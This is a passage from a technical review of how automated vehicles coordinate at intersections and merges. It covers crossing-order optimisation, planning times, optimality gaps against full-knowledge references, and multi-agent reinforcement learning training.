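| B1, A1, B2, A2 | 1, 4, 7, 10 | 17 | 10 |

First come, first served gives the order A1, B1, A2, B2 and a total delay of 13 seconds. The best order, A1, A2, B1, B2, halves the delay to 6.5 seconds because it switches between streams once instead of three times. B1 waits longer, 3.5 seconds instead of 2, because it has to let A2 through even though it could reach the zone first.

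In longer queues, that unfairness can become serious. Suppose ten A cars can arrive at intervals of 1.5 seconds from time zero, and B1 is the only car on the other road. Total delay is lowest if B1 waits for all ten, which delays it by 15.5 seconds and the others not at all. If B1 went second, the total would be 24.5 seconds. If A cars kept coming, a controller that minimised only total delay could hold B1 for a very long time. Dresner and Stone ruled this out by requiring that every vehicle eventually cross, even if the others would be better off leaving it stranded.

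The ranking of the orders in the table also depends on the objective. Some planners minimise the makespan, which is the time at which the last vehicle finishes. The order B1, B2, A1, A2 has an earlier last entry than the order A1, B1, B2, A2, but a higher total delay.

### Counting the orders and skipping most of them

With $n_1$ to $n_4$ cars in four lanes, the number of passing orders is

$$\frac{(n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4)!}{n_1!\,n_2!\,n_3!\,n_4!}$$

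With four lanes, two cars per lane can cross in 2,520 orders, three in 369,600, and five in about 11.7 billion. A computer that checked a million orders per second would need over three hours for the last case. Zhang, Li and Li (2022), in *Coordinating CAV Swarms at Intersections with a Deep Learning Model*, put the count for 40 vehicles at about $8\times10^{47}$, but that is 40 factorial, which includes orders in which cars would have to drive through the ones ahead. If the 40 cars are spread evenly over the twelve lanes of their intersection, roughly $1.5\times10^{36}$ orders are feasible, still far too many to list.

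Solvers for mixed-integer programs use branch and bound to avoid listing every crossing order. The solver sets one binary variable at a time and calculates a lower bound on the delay of all the orders that remain possible. If that bound is higher than the delay of a schedule it has already found, the solver discards all of those orders.

In the four-car example, suppose the solver has found the schedule with 6.5 seconds of delay but has not yet proved it the best. It first tries B1 before A1. A1 then cannot enter before 4 seconds or A2 before 5, so the total delay is at least 7.5 seconds regardless of when B2 enters. That rules out all three orders that start with B1. With A1 first, the solver next tries B1 before A2. B1 then enters at 3 seconds at the earliest, B2 at 4 and A2 at 6, so the total delay is at least 8 seconds, which rules out two more orders. Only one of the six orders remains,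 so the schedule already found is optimal.

With many cars, the early bounds are often too weak to rule out much. Solvers usually get a bound by letting the undecided binary variables take fractional values. If $M$ is 20 and every $k$ in the example is one half, the two inequalities require only that no car enters more than 7 seconds before a car it conflicts with. All four cars can then enter at their earliest times, so the bound is zero. The solver has to fix several variables before its bounds become useful, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Zhang and colleagues write that such programs are often intractable above 20 vehicles.

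Several groups keep the mixed-integer program but make it smaller:

- Le and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Distributed Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming for Mixed-Traffic Intersection Control*, start from the fractional solution, fix the binary variables that look certain, and solve a much smaller program for the rest. Their controller sets traffic lights as well as the speeds of CAVs.
- Ge, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Centralized Coordination of Connected Vehicles at Intersections using Graphical Mixed Integer Optimization*, give each incoming lane a variable instead of each vehicle, so that the number of lanes limits the size of the program.
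- Faris, Zanon and Falcone (2024), in *Optimization-based Heuristic for Vehicle Dynamic Coordination in Mixed Traffic Intersections*, begin with an existing order and test swaps between groups of vehicles that keep getting in each other's way. In simulation, this was up to a hundred times faster than solving the full program, with results close to the optimum.

### Reservations

Dresner and Stone's reservation manager decides each car's request by simulation, without searching over possible crossing orders. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time and speed, its size, and how hard it can accelerate and brake. The manager divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's passage across it. It first simulates the car accelerating as hard as it can from the moment it enters and, if that fails, crossing at constant speed. It refuses the request if, on both trajectories,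 the car would touch a tile that is reserved for another car at that moment. Each request takes at most two simulations, and a refused car must wait up to half a second before asking again.

Some of these rules came from early failures. The first version allowed only constant speed inside the intersection, so a car that had slowed down while waiting had to cross slowly. This held up the next car, and traffic crept along until it deadlocked. Cars further back in a queue also caused congestion by reserving tiles that the front car needed. The manager now uses each car's announced arrival time and speed to estimate how far away it is. After refusing a car, it refuses any car that seems to be further back in the same lane until one in front gets a reservation.

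The scheme is designed so that cars that follow the protocol never collide in the intersection, barring a gross malfunction. A lost message may delay a car but does not make the crossing unsafe, because a car may not enter without a confirmed reservation. The scheme has no similar guarantee about delay. The manager never changes a reservation to allow a better order, so it cannot find the order that would halve the delay for the four cars in the example.

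### Speed profiles for a fixed order

Once the controller has fixed the order, the binary variables disappear and only the speeds remain. Optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system at the lowest cost, sometimes gives the answer as a formula. *A Long-Duration Autonomy Approach to Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) compares its own method with an optimal-control scheme in which a car's best acceleration, when no constraint gets in the way, changes linearly over time. If the cost is squared acceleration and the arrival speed is free, a car at distance $d$ with speed $v_0$ that must enter the zone after $T$ seconds should accelerate at

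$$u(t)=\frac{3\,(d-v_0T)}{T^{3}}\,(T-t)$$

A car 100 m away at 10 m/s would arrive after 10 seconds. If its slot starts at 12 seconds, it should brake at about 0.42 m/s² at first, ease off steadily, and enter at 7.5 m/s.

A car that enters the zone more slowly also takes longer to clear it. A car that needs 0.7 seconds at 10 m/s needs 0.93 seconds at 7.5 m/s, so the next car may need a later slot. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the gaps in advance, at 2 seconds after a left turn and 1.5 seconds otherwise. These gaps are slightly larger than necessary, to allow for position errors and late messages.

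When constraints do affect the plan, a solver computes it. Luo and colleagues have the cars plan one after another in order of priority. Each car draws up a chart of time against distance, marks the blocks that cars with higher priority will occupy, and looks for a speed profile that passes below them all, so that it arrives after those cars have gone. This is a quadratic program without binary variables, which can be solved to optimality quickly. A car may not go ahead of one with higher priority, even when there is room, because breaking the order could lead to deadlock. Each car gets the best plan given the plans of the cars before it, but the combined plan may not be the best for the group, since an early car does not consider how its plan affects later ones.

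A plan also goes out of date as soon as a car brakes a little late. To correct for this, a controller using model predictive control plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first step, measures where the cars are and plans again. *A Spatial-Domain Coordinated Control Method for CAVs at Unsignalized Intersections* (Zhao, Murgovski and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to traffic that includes human drivers. Its controller plans when each car reaches each point on its path, instead of where the car is at each time. A rule such as "B reaches the zone after A has left it" then becomes one linear inequality between two arrival times, and the same form covers following, merging and diverging.

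Repeated planning corrects small errors but does not by itself guarantee safety. A controller that plans 3 seconds ahead can approve a speed from which the car needs 4 seconds to stop, and then have no safe plan left. Designers can prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a state the car can safely stay in, such as a stop before the zone.

### Searching for the order

Intersection planning resembles multi-agent path finding, a well-studied robotics problem in which many robots must reach their goals without colliding. Li, Hoang and colleagues (2023) turned to path finding in *Intersection Coordination with Priority-Based Search for Autonomous Vehicles* because they considered MILP too slow for real-time use.

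Conflict-based search, one method from that field, plans every car as if it were alone, looks for a clash, and splits the problem in two, with one car giving way in each half. In the four-car example, it starts with every car at its earliest time and finds that A1 and B1 are too close. The total delay is at least 3.5 seconds if B1 waits and at least 7.5 if A1 waits, so the search continues with B1 waiting. A2 and B1 then clash, and making B1 wait again gives a plan with no clashes and 6.5 seconds of delay. If the search always continues with the unfinished plan that has the least delay, and the separate plans are themselves optimal, the first plan without clashes is the best one. Unlike listing pairs in advance, the search skips pairs that would not have met. Dense traffic causes many clashes, however, and the tree of splits can still grow exponentially.

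*On the Capacity of Future Lane-Free Urban Infrastructure* (2026) uses this method in a controller called OptWULF, which can resolve a clash by moving a car sideways or delaying it, whichever gives the better plan. *Multi-agent Path Finding for Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2024) presents a search over passing orders that finds an optimal plan whenever any plan exists.

Monte Carlo tree search gives up the guarantee of an optimum in exchange for a fixed computing time. Xu and colleagues build an order one car at a time, so that each branch of the tree is a partial order such as "C, then B". To judge a branch, the program completes the order, computes its total delay and passes the score back up the tree. It then chooses the next branch to extend by the rule

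$$\arg\max_i\; Q_i+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $Q_i$ is the score of branch $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $n_i$ is the number of visits to it, and $n$ is the number of visits to the point where it splits off. The first term favours branches that have done well and the second those that the search has neglected, with $C$ setting the balance. When completing an order, the program mostly adds cars by earliest arrival, which gives more realistic scores than adding them at random. The search can stop at any moment and return the best order so far.

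Xu and colleagues checked tree search on one scene with 20 vehicles by evaluating every feasible order, nearly 10 billion of them. The order that tree search found in 0.1 seconds ranked 648th. First in, first out ranked about 4.56 billionth, close to the middle, so in that scene it did little better than a random order. In continuous traffic, tree search improved more on first in, first out as the junction got busier. It cut the average delay from 1.3 to 0.4 seconds at 150 vehicles per lane per hour, and from 41.7 to 4.9 seconds at 450.

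Plain tree search performs worse as the number of cars grows. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to propose a crossing order, and used tree search only to improve it. For one scene with 40 vehicles, the total delay was 56 percent lower than with the earlier tree search and 65 percent lower than with first in, first out. They spent about 50 days evaluating 60 million other orders for the scene and found nothing clearly better, but there are $10^{36}$ possible orders, so the best one remains unknown. The method needs a separately trained network for each number of vehicles, and training takes up to 48 hours.

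In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2025) use tree search over the cars' joint actions rather than over passing orders. This suits traffic with human drivers who will not keep to an assigned order.

### Adding one vehicle at a time

Some recent methods treat the problem as geometry. They plot car A's progress along its path on one axis and car B's on the other, so each point gives the positions of both cars. The points where both cars would be in the conflict zone at once form a rectangle. A plan is a line that avoids this rectangle as it runs from the bottom left corner, where both cars start, to the top right, where both have finished. The side on which the line passes the rectangle determines which car goes first, so these methods no longer need a binary variable for the passing order.

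With $N$ cars the chart has $N$ dimensions, and searching it directly is far too slow. *Two-dimensional Decompositions of High-dimensional Configurations for Efficient Multi-vehicle Coordination at Intelligent Intersections* (Akbari and Thunberg, 2025) first solves the problem for two cars. It then treats progress along their joint plan as one axis, puts a third car on the other, and solves the resulting two-dimensional problem. Each additional car requires solving one more such problem. In a two-dimensional chart with rectangular obstacles, the shortest route runs between the obstacles' corners, so a graph search can find it.

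Akbari and Thunberg prove that the final plan is free of collisions. Adding a car can slow or pause the earlier cars' joint plan, but those cars still pass through the same combinations of positions, which were already safe. The plan is only near-optimal, because earlier choices stay fixed and the result depends on the sequence in which the program adds the cars. A car added last may still cross first. When Akbari and Thunberg tried every sequence for scenes with seven and eight cars, the best plan was about 1.2 percent longer than a lower bound on the chart. For six cars sharing two paths, it was 11 percent longer, although some of that gap is due to a loose bound.

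The computation grows at most in proportion to $Nr^2$, where $N$ is the number of cars and $r$ is the number of conflict points. If every pair of cars conflicts, doubling the number of cars multiplies $r$ by about four and this upper bound by about 32. By comparison, going from 20 to 40 cars in four equal lanes multiplies the number of possible passing orders by about 400 billion.

The original method measures a plan by its straight-line length on the chart, which is a rough stand-in for time. If two cars each have 100 m to go, driving together gives a line 141 m long and driving one after the other gives 200 m. The second plan is 41 percent longer but takes twice the time. In *Energy- and Time-Efficient Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Planning Using Augmented DAG Search*, Akbari, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2026) correct this by counting only the fastest car's progress at each moment, and prove that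 the new length is proportional to the shortest possible travel time. They also add a term for the energy cars use to accelerate and overcome air resistance. The search must then track speeds as well as positions, which raises the upper bound on computation to $Nr^3$. They report that the method scales to 40 vehicles.

### Merges

A merge has only two queues to interleave, so a computer can often try every order. Two queues of ten cars have only 184,756 possible orders. Xu and colleagues note that planning by enumeration works well at ramps but becomes too slow at intersections.

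Spacing is harder at a merge because the cars stay in the same lane afterwards. Suppose a car joins a motorway at 15 m/s and accelerates at 1 m/s², while the car behind it is already travelling at 25 m/s. The first car needs 10 seconds to match that speed, during which the second gains 50 m on it. To avoid braking, the second car must enter the merge 50 m further back than the normal following distance, which at its speed means 2 seconds later. A fixed gap, such as the 1 second in the four-car example, is therefore not enough. The planner has to check the distance between the cars at every moment until their speeds match, and the right gap depends on the speed profiles it is still choosing.

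The exits of an intersection pose the same problem, for example when one car turns slowly into a lane just ahead of another going straight on at speed. Dresner and Stone handle it by requiring a longer time gap on the tiles at the edge of the grid. Only cars leaving by the same lane share those tiles, so other cars can still pass close to one another in the middle. *Accelerating Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) combines one constraint for cars from different lanes with another for cars in the same lane, and describes extending this from intersections to merges as straightforward.

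### How long planning takes

The published solution times differ enormously, partly because they come from different computers and cover different parts of the task.

| Planner | Vehicles | Time | Hardware | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, one mixed-integer program | 12 | 13.2 hours | Intel i7-10700F | Order and speeds |
| Luo and colleagues, tree search, then one car at a time | 12 | 14.1 s | Intel i7-10700F | Order and speeds |
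| Akbari and Thunberg, MILP baseline | 20 | 1.93 s | Apple M4 | Schedule |
| Akbari and Thunberg, two-dimensional method | 20 | 0.047 s | Apple M4 | Order and relative speeds |
| Xu and colleagues, tree search | 20 | 0.1 s | Unspecified PC | Order and entry times |
| Zhang and colleagues, learned order and tree search | 40 | 0.14 s | Intel i7 and Nvidia RTX 3080 | Order and entry times |

One mixed-integer program took 13 hours for 12 vehicles, while another took 2 seconds for 20. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers formulated them. Luo and colleagues use two binary variables per vehicle for every tenth of a second, or 9,600 for 12 vehicles over 40 seconds. With one binary variable per pair of vehicles, 12 vehicles sharing a single zone need at most 66. The 13-hour result is a reason for caution about Luo and colleagues' formulation, but it does not show that exact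 planning for 12 cars is impossible in real time.

Even a planning time of 14.1 seconds is too slow for the junction that Luo and colleagues simulate. At the 15 m/s limit, a car covers the 100 m approach in under 7 seconds, so it would reach the junction before its plan was ready. Calculating the speed profiles takes most of the planning time, since the tree search for the crossing order takes less than 0.1 seconds. Luo and colleagues suggest planning over a shorter horizon and repeating the calculation as the cars move.

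Akbari and Thunberg's comparison needs care for a different reason. Their method ran 41 times faster than the MILP baseline and also cleared the intersection sooner, in 136 seconds on average against 288. A near-optimal method cannot beat an exact one on the same problem, so the two must have been solving different problems. Akbari and Thunberg explain that the baseline treats every stretch of a shared path as a separate resource and makes cars wait even when there is enough room, whereas their method merges overlapping stretches into one obstacle. The shorter crossing time therefore comes from a less cautious model of the road, and an exact solver using that model would do at least as well, given enough time.

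## Why full knowledge is used as the yardstick, and when it misleads

Cars with partial information cannot beat the best plan of a controller that knows everything, just as a near-optimal planner cannot beat an exact one. Researchers therefore compare decentralised policies with full-knowledge references to estimate how much delay the policies could still avoid. The estimate is only as accurate as the reference, and better learning can remove only part of the difference in delay between a policy and the reference.

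### The upper-bound argument

A central controller that receives everything the cars at a junction observe can compute what each car's decentralised policy would do and command exactly that. Its best achievable average delay is therefore no worse than theirs. If it receives the cars' true positions but not their noisy sensor readings, it can simulate readings with the same probabilities and get the same average delay.

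*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves a more detailed version of this argument. In terms of the highest expected reward $V$ that a group of agents can achieve, it gives

$$V_{\text{local}}\le V_{\text{delayed}}\le V_{\text{shared}}\le V_{\text{state}}$$

For $V_{\text{local}}$, each agent knows only its own observations and actions. For $V_{\text{delayed}}$, it also learns what the others observed and did, one step late. If cars decide every half second, this corresponds to a radio link with a half-second delay. For $V_{\text{shared}}$, all the agents share their observations immediately, and for $V_{\text{state}}$, a single controller sees the true state. A faster link cannot lower the best achievable reward, because agents that share observations immediately could ignore each other's newest ones for a step.

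A full-knowledge reference bounds a policy's performance only if the reference is a true optimum and both have the same objective, available actions, and model of vehicles and drivers. The bound applies to average performance, so when human drivers behave partly at random, a policy can beat the reference in a single scene by luck.

### Absolute and relative gaps

The optimality gap is the difference in a stated measure, such as total delay, between a policy and the reference. If the policy's delay is $J_\pi$ and the reference's is $J_{\text{ref}}$, the absolute and relative gaps are

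$$G=J_\pi-J_{\text{ref}},\qquad g=\frac{J_\pi-J_{\text{ref}}}{J_{\text{ref}}}$$

In the earlier example with four cars, first come, first served caused 13 seconds of delay, and the best order caused 6.5 seconds. The absolute gap is therefore 6.5 seconds, or about 1.6 seconds per car. The relative gap is 100 percent.

The relative gap depends heavily on the measure. If each of the four cars needs 12 seconds on an empty road, the total travel times are 61 and 54.5 seconds, and the relative gap is only 12 percent for the same driving. In light traffic, a delay of 0.3 seconds against 0.1 is a relative gap of 200 percent, but no passenger would notice the difference. Percentages of reward are even less reliable, because adding a constant to every episode's reward changes the percentage without changing how any car drives.

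### Why the best decentralised policy is rarely available

It would be fairer to compare a learned policy with the best policy that uses the same local observations, but nobody can compute that policy for a realistic junction. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) prove that solving a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of those for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The result rules out a general polynomial-time algorithm like those for a controller that sees the full state. The problem for a single controller with incomplete observations is between these two in difficulty, and the known exact methods for solving it take exponential time.

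The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. Each sees a randomly chosen position in a large grid and must name a tile for it without communicating. The agents fail if their two tiles break the rules of the puzzle, for example because neighbouring tiles don't match. To be certain of success, they must agree in advance on a valid layout for the whole grid. Revealing two positions in a 1,024 by 1,024 grid takes only 40 steps, but each agent's policy has to specify more than a million tiles. Cars with local observations have a similar difficulty, because each car's action has to fit whatever the others might have observed.

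Even for toy problems, computing time grows very quickly with the number of steps. In one problem from *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions*, two agents must work out which of two doors hides a tiger. A search that used the full-state bound to discard bad policies took 0.31 seconds for three steps and five days for four. The tighter bound, which assumes that observations are shared one step late, cut the four-step time to under an hour, but four steps cover only 2 seconds of driving for a car that decides every half second.

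Some decentralised problems are easier to solve. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the complexity falls to NP-complete if the agents' observations together reveal the full state and no agent affects another's state or observations. Cars at a junction do not meet these conditions, because they block one another's view and human drivers react to them.

### Three losses in one gap

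Comparing four controllers divides the gap into three losses. The delays in this table are invented for illustration.

| Controller | Average delay | Added loss | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum with knowledge of all future arrivals | 5 s | | |
| Optimum with knowledge of the present state | 6 s | 1 s from unknown arrivals | Earlier notice of approaching cars |
| Best policy using local observations | 8 s | 2 s from missing information | Better sensors, more messages, roadside cameras |
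| Learned policy | 10 s | 2 s from imperfect learning | More training, better algorithms, larger networks |

Comparing only the first and last controllers gives a gap of 5 seconds, or 100 percent, but even a perfect learning algorithm would save only 2 of those seconds. The losses can also affect one another. For example, extra messages reduce the loss from missing information, but they give each car more inputs to interpret and may make learning harder.

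A controller can cause avoidable delay when it lacks data on later arrivals. For example, car B might be able to enter a junction immediately while five cars on the crossing road are due 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds from now. Under the same spacing rules as in the four-car example, sending B first delays each of the others by 2 seconds, or 10 in total, while holding B until they have passed delays B by 8 seconds. A controller that has data on only the first two cars calculates a total delay of 4 seconds if it sends B first and 5 if it holds B, so it sends B and adds 2 seconds of avoidable delay. Data on how often more cars follow could improve its decisions on average, but it would still sometimes be wrong.

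To estimate the delay with perfect foresight, researchers can simulate many runs of arrivals, find the best plan for each in hindsight and average the results. *Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (2014) sets out the proof that this gives a lower bound on the delay of any controller without foresight. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) notes that such bounds can be quite loose. Adding a penalty for using information about the future can tighten them. With an ideal penalty, the bound equals the lowest delay possible without foresight, but finding that penalty requires already knowing the solution. The bound without a penalty is sometimes good enough, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) reports for a model of ride-sharing.

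The other two losses are harder to separate because the best local policy is usually unknown. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) addresses this by finding a good local policy and proving an upper limit on what any local policy can score. In a standard test problem in which robots push boxes for 100 steps, the best local policy it found scored 2,433.5 points and the limit was 2,453.4. A controller that saw the full state could score 2,628.1. A better local policy could therefore close at most 20 points of the 195-point gap. The other 90 percent is due to missing information, and more training would not reduce it.

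The result was less clear for two robots on a small grid over 20 steps. The local policy earned 14.69, the ceiling was 17.13, and the full-state value was 18.81. At least 41 percent of the gap between the local policy and the full-state value comes from missing information, but the rest could come from either missing information or the policy itself.

Missing information does not always worsen performance much. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) compares learned traffic-light controllers for three junctions in a row. A central controller with data on all the traffic had the lowest travel times, but separate controllers with only local information did only slightly worse. Both approaches used the same learning algorithm, so the comparison is cleaner than one between a learned policy and a hand-designed planner.

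Splitting up the decisions can also be harmless in itself. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) studies how vehicles choose routes through a road network. If every autonomous vehicle already tries to minimise the total cost to society, a central planner that routes all of them cannot reach a better equilibrium, provided that travel times rise with traffic in a suitably regular way. This result covers only equilibria, but cars at a junction have to get through safely without first settling into one.

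### The price of decentralisation

In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between decentralised policies and a near-optimal central solution, using problems small enough to compute one. The study is about maintaining engineering systems, so its percentages do not carry over to traffic, but it shows what such a comparison can reveal.

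Four components wear out over time, and a separate agent maintains each one. At every step, each agent does nothing, inspects its component or repairs it, but inspections are sometimes wrong. The system works if at least $k$ of the four components work, so one failure stops it when $k=4$, and one working component is enough when $k=1$.

The reference is a central controller that pools all the inspection results but does not know the true damage. Bhustali and colleagues trained nine learning algorithms ten times each and estimated the costs over 100,000 simulated runs. They define the price of decentralisation as the relative gap in expected cost. This gap averaged 0.3 percent with $k=4$ and 10.3 percent with $k=1$ for the best runs of the seven algorithms in which agents choose their actions separately.

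Each agent can look after its own component when the system needs all of them to work. If the system needs only one, the cheapest plan is to maintain one or two and let the rest fail, so the agents need to agree on which to maintain. A junction is more like the second case, because when two cars meet, exactly one should give way.

Some of the 10.3 percent comes from imperfect learning rather than a lack of information. In one of the seven algorithms, every agent has all the pooled information but still chooses its own action. With $k=1$, this algorithm's best run had a gap of 6.8 percent, slightly larger than the 6.3 percent of the best algorithm with only local information. The agents with pooled information could in principle have copied the central plan, so their gap must come from imperfect learning.

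A simple game isolates the same problem. Two agents each choose one of three actions. There is nothing to observe, so a central controller has no information advantage. One pair of actions earns 11 points and a safer pair earns 7, but if one agent tries for the 11 and the other for the 7, they lose 30. Algorithms that chose the two actions together reliably found the 11-point pair, while some of those that chose them separately mostly ended up with the 7-point pair.

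The central reference also reveals a shortfall that a weaker baseline would hide. With $k=1$, the same seven algorithms cost 6 to 15 percent more than the central reference, but they would look like a clear success if compared only with the best hand-designed maintenance rule, since they cost 17 to 24 percent less than that rule.

However, the reference is uncertain. With $k=1$, its cost is 50.4, but the solver's approximate lower bound is 43.7. If a plan with a cost of 43.7 existed, the best local policy's gap would be about 23 percent instead of 6.3 percent. With $k=4$, one local policy's cost was slightly lower than the reference's (746.6 against 747.5), but the difference is within the sampling error.

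### Comparing choices instead of outcomes

A policy can complete every run by waiting whenever another car is near, so a high success rate may hide poor coordination. Han, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *Policy Optimality Measurement for Multi-Vehicle Decision-Making*, therefore compare a policy's choices with those of a central reference. They use Monte Carlo tree search to estimate the value $Q(s,\mathbf a)$ of each joint action $\mathbf a$ in traffic state $s$, and turn the values into probabilities:

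$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\mathbf a)/\kappa}}{\sum_{\mathbf a'}e^{Q(s,\mathbf a')/\kappa}}$$

The temperature $\kappa$ controls how evenly the probability is spread. At a low temperature, nearly all of it goes to the best action. They then compare the result with the learned policy $\pi_\theta$ using the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and convert it into a score between 0 and 1:

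$$D=\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(\mathbf a\mid s)},\qquad M=e^{-D}$$

The score is 1 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It falls sharply if the policy almost never takes an action to which the reference assigns a high probability. Han and colleagues chose the forward version of the divergence because it exposes policies that ignore an important manoeuvre.

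They tested learned policies on a straight, four-lane urban road 250 m long. One policy mostly kept its speed or accelerated, regardless of traffic. Its score ranged from 0.25 to 0.96, and it chose the reference's best joint action only 6.74 percent of the time. Their own method stayed above 0.91 and matched the best joint action 15.73 percent of the time. Separate scores for steering and speed showed that some training methods produced good lane changes but poorer speed control, or the reverse. When Han and colleagues set the reward for cooperation too high, the cars learned to stay still because that made them more predictable to one another.

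These scores help diagnose what a policy has learned. They are weaker evidence that a policy can be bad despite a high success rate, because Han and colleagues do not report success rates alongside them.

Han and colleagues also describe the reference as ground truth, which is too strong. If there are only two joint actions, worth 10 and 9 points, and the temperature is 1, the reference gives them probabilities of 73 and 27 percent. A policy that always takes the better action gives the other a probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite and the score is 0. A policy that chooses by coin toss scores 0.90. At a temperature of 0.1, the coin toss scores only 0.50. They do not state which temperature they used, so a score of 0.91 is hard to interpret.

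The search's estimates may also be far from the true values. Tree search approaches those values as the number of simulated futures grows without limit, but the reference uses 1,200. Each car has nine possible actions, so two cars have 81 joint actions and four have 6,561, too many for the search to try each one once. At the test's highest traffic flow and the road's design speed of 60 km/h, about twelve cars would be on the road at a time, and if all were CAVs, they would have about 280 billion joint actions. It helps that the method can rule out groups of similar dangerous actions together, but the search is still not exhaustive. *A Value Based Parallel Update MCTS Method for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision Making* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) originally tested the method with two CAVs and four human-driven cars.

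That earlier version also runs its search in a copy of the simulator, with the same model of human drivers. Its values are at best correct for simulated drivers and for the chosen reward, which gives 30 points for reaching a target and deducts 50 for a collision. Han, Zhang and Meng criticise hand-made rewards because policies can exploit them, but their reference depends on a reward too. The reference also uses the full traffic state, whereas the learned policies choose actions from local information, so a score below 1 may reflect missing information rather than poor learning. Comparing policies that have the same information is more useful than measuring how far any one policy is from 1.

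### When the reference is not an upper bound

Many central references violate at least one condition of the upper-bound argument. Often they keep cars on fixed paths, as the reference in the CoopDistill tests does. A policy that can also steer has more actions available, so it may outperform them despite having less information.

A short planning horizon can cause the same problem. In the example of car B and the five crossing cars, suppose the controller has data on all five but counts only the delay that builds up in the next 2 seconds. Sending B appears to add 1 second of delay and holding it 2 seconds, so the controller sends B, although this causes more delay overall. A policy trained on complete episodes could learn to hold B.

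Researchers also often stop a solver before it has found the optimum. Suppose the best plan a solver finds in the four-car example before time runs out is first-come-first-served, which has 13 seconds of delay. A policy that achieves 10.5 seconds then appears to beat the reference, although the best possible delay is 6.5 seconds. An interrupted solver usually provides a lower bound on the delay of every possible plan. That bound is a valid yardstick even if the solver's plan is not, but it may be too far below the optimum to be useful.

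Finally, the reference may have the wrong model of human drivers. If the model overestimates the gaps they leave, the reference will hold cars back unnecessarily. If it predicts that they will yield when they do not, the reference's cars will have to brake hard and lose time. A policy trained among the same drivers used in the test may avoid these errors.

If a policy beats the reference by more than the sampling error, the reference was not the optimum for that test. For instance, learned policies have beaten a central reference based on a potential game, but this does not show that cars coordinate better with less information. A weak reference is a problem even when no policy beats it, because a policy can perform almost as well as a poor plan and still be far from the best one.

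### A small gap is not evidence of safety

A policy can reduce its delay by leaving less time between cars. In the four-car example, cars from different roads must enter at least 3 seconds apart. If a policy keeps the first-come-first-served order but leaves only 2 seconds, the total delay falls from 13 to 7 seconds. Its gap to the optimum is then only 8 percent, although every car after the first enters too soon.

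*Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) gives an example from simulation, in which a learned controller achieved a throughput of 55.6 to 56.5 vehicles per minute at every penetration rate from 0 to 100 percent. Safety violations varied much more and rose again at full penetration, to about 5,400. Judged by throughput alone, the controller would seem to work equally well at every penetration rate.

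Rare crashes barely affect average delay. If one in 10,000 eight-car scenes ends in a collision that delays two of the cars by 60 seconds each, the average delay rises by only 0.0015 seconds per car. That is far too little to notice in a normal comparison, so researchers need to measure collisions separately and over many more scenes.

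## How vehicles learn to coordinate without a central controller

The decentralised policies in these comparisons start as neural networks with random parameters. Training runs the cars through many simulated scenes and adjusts the parameters to make actions followed by high rewards more likely. Most methods use centralised training with decentralised execution, because a simulator can supply the position and speed of every car.

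### One training step

Suppose four CAVs approach a junction and all use the same network, called the actor. Each car feeds in its own observations, such as its speed, its distance from the conflict zone and the positions of a few neighbours. The network returns a probability for each action, perhaps 40 percent for braking, 35 percent for holding speed and 25 percent for accelerating. The program randomly draws an action for each car using these probabilities, so that the cars try alternatives. The simulator then moves all four cars and returns a reward. Amato notes that sharing one actor speeds up learning because every car's experience improves it. The cars can still behave differently because their observations differ.

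A second network, the critic, receives the joint state and estimates how much reward is still to come. The program uses these estimates to calculate the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the critic's estimate:

$$A_t\approx R_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward for the step, $V$ the critic's estimate and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If the estimate was 10 points before the step, the reward for the step was −1 point and the new estimate is 14, then with $\gamma=0.99$ the advantage is about 2.9. Training makes the actions the cars took in that step more likely. It also adjusts the critic to bring its estimates closer to the rewards that followed. After training, the cars need only the actor.

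A large update based on a few lucky scenes can ruin a policy that was working. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far each update can go, and its multi-agent version, MAPPO, combines that limit with a joint critic. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, train the actor to maximise

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{Bn}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\min\big(r_i^kA_i^k,\;\mathrm{clip}(r_i^k,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i^k\big)+\sigma\,S\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_i^k)\big)\Big]$$

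$$r_i^k=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^k\mid o_i^k)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_i^k\mid o_i^k)}$$

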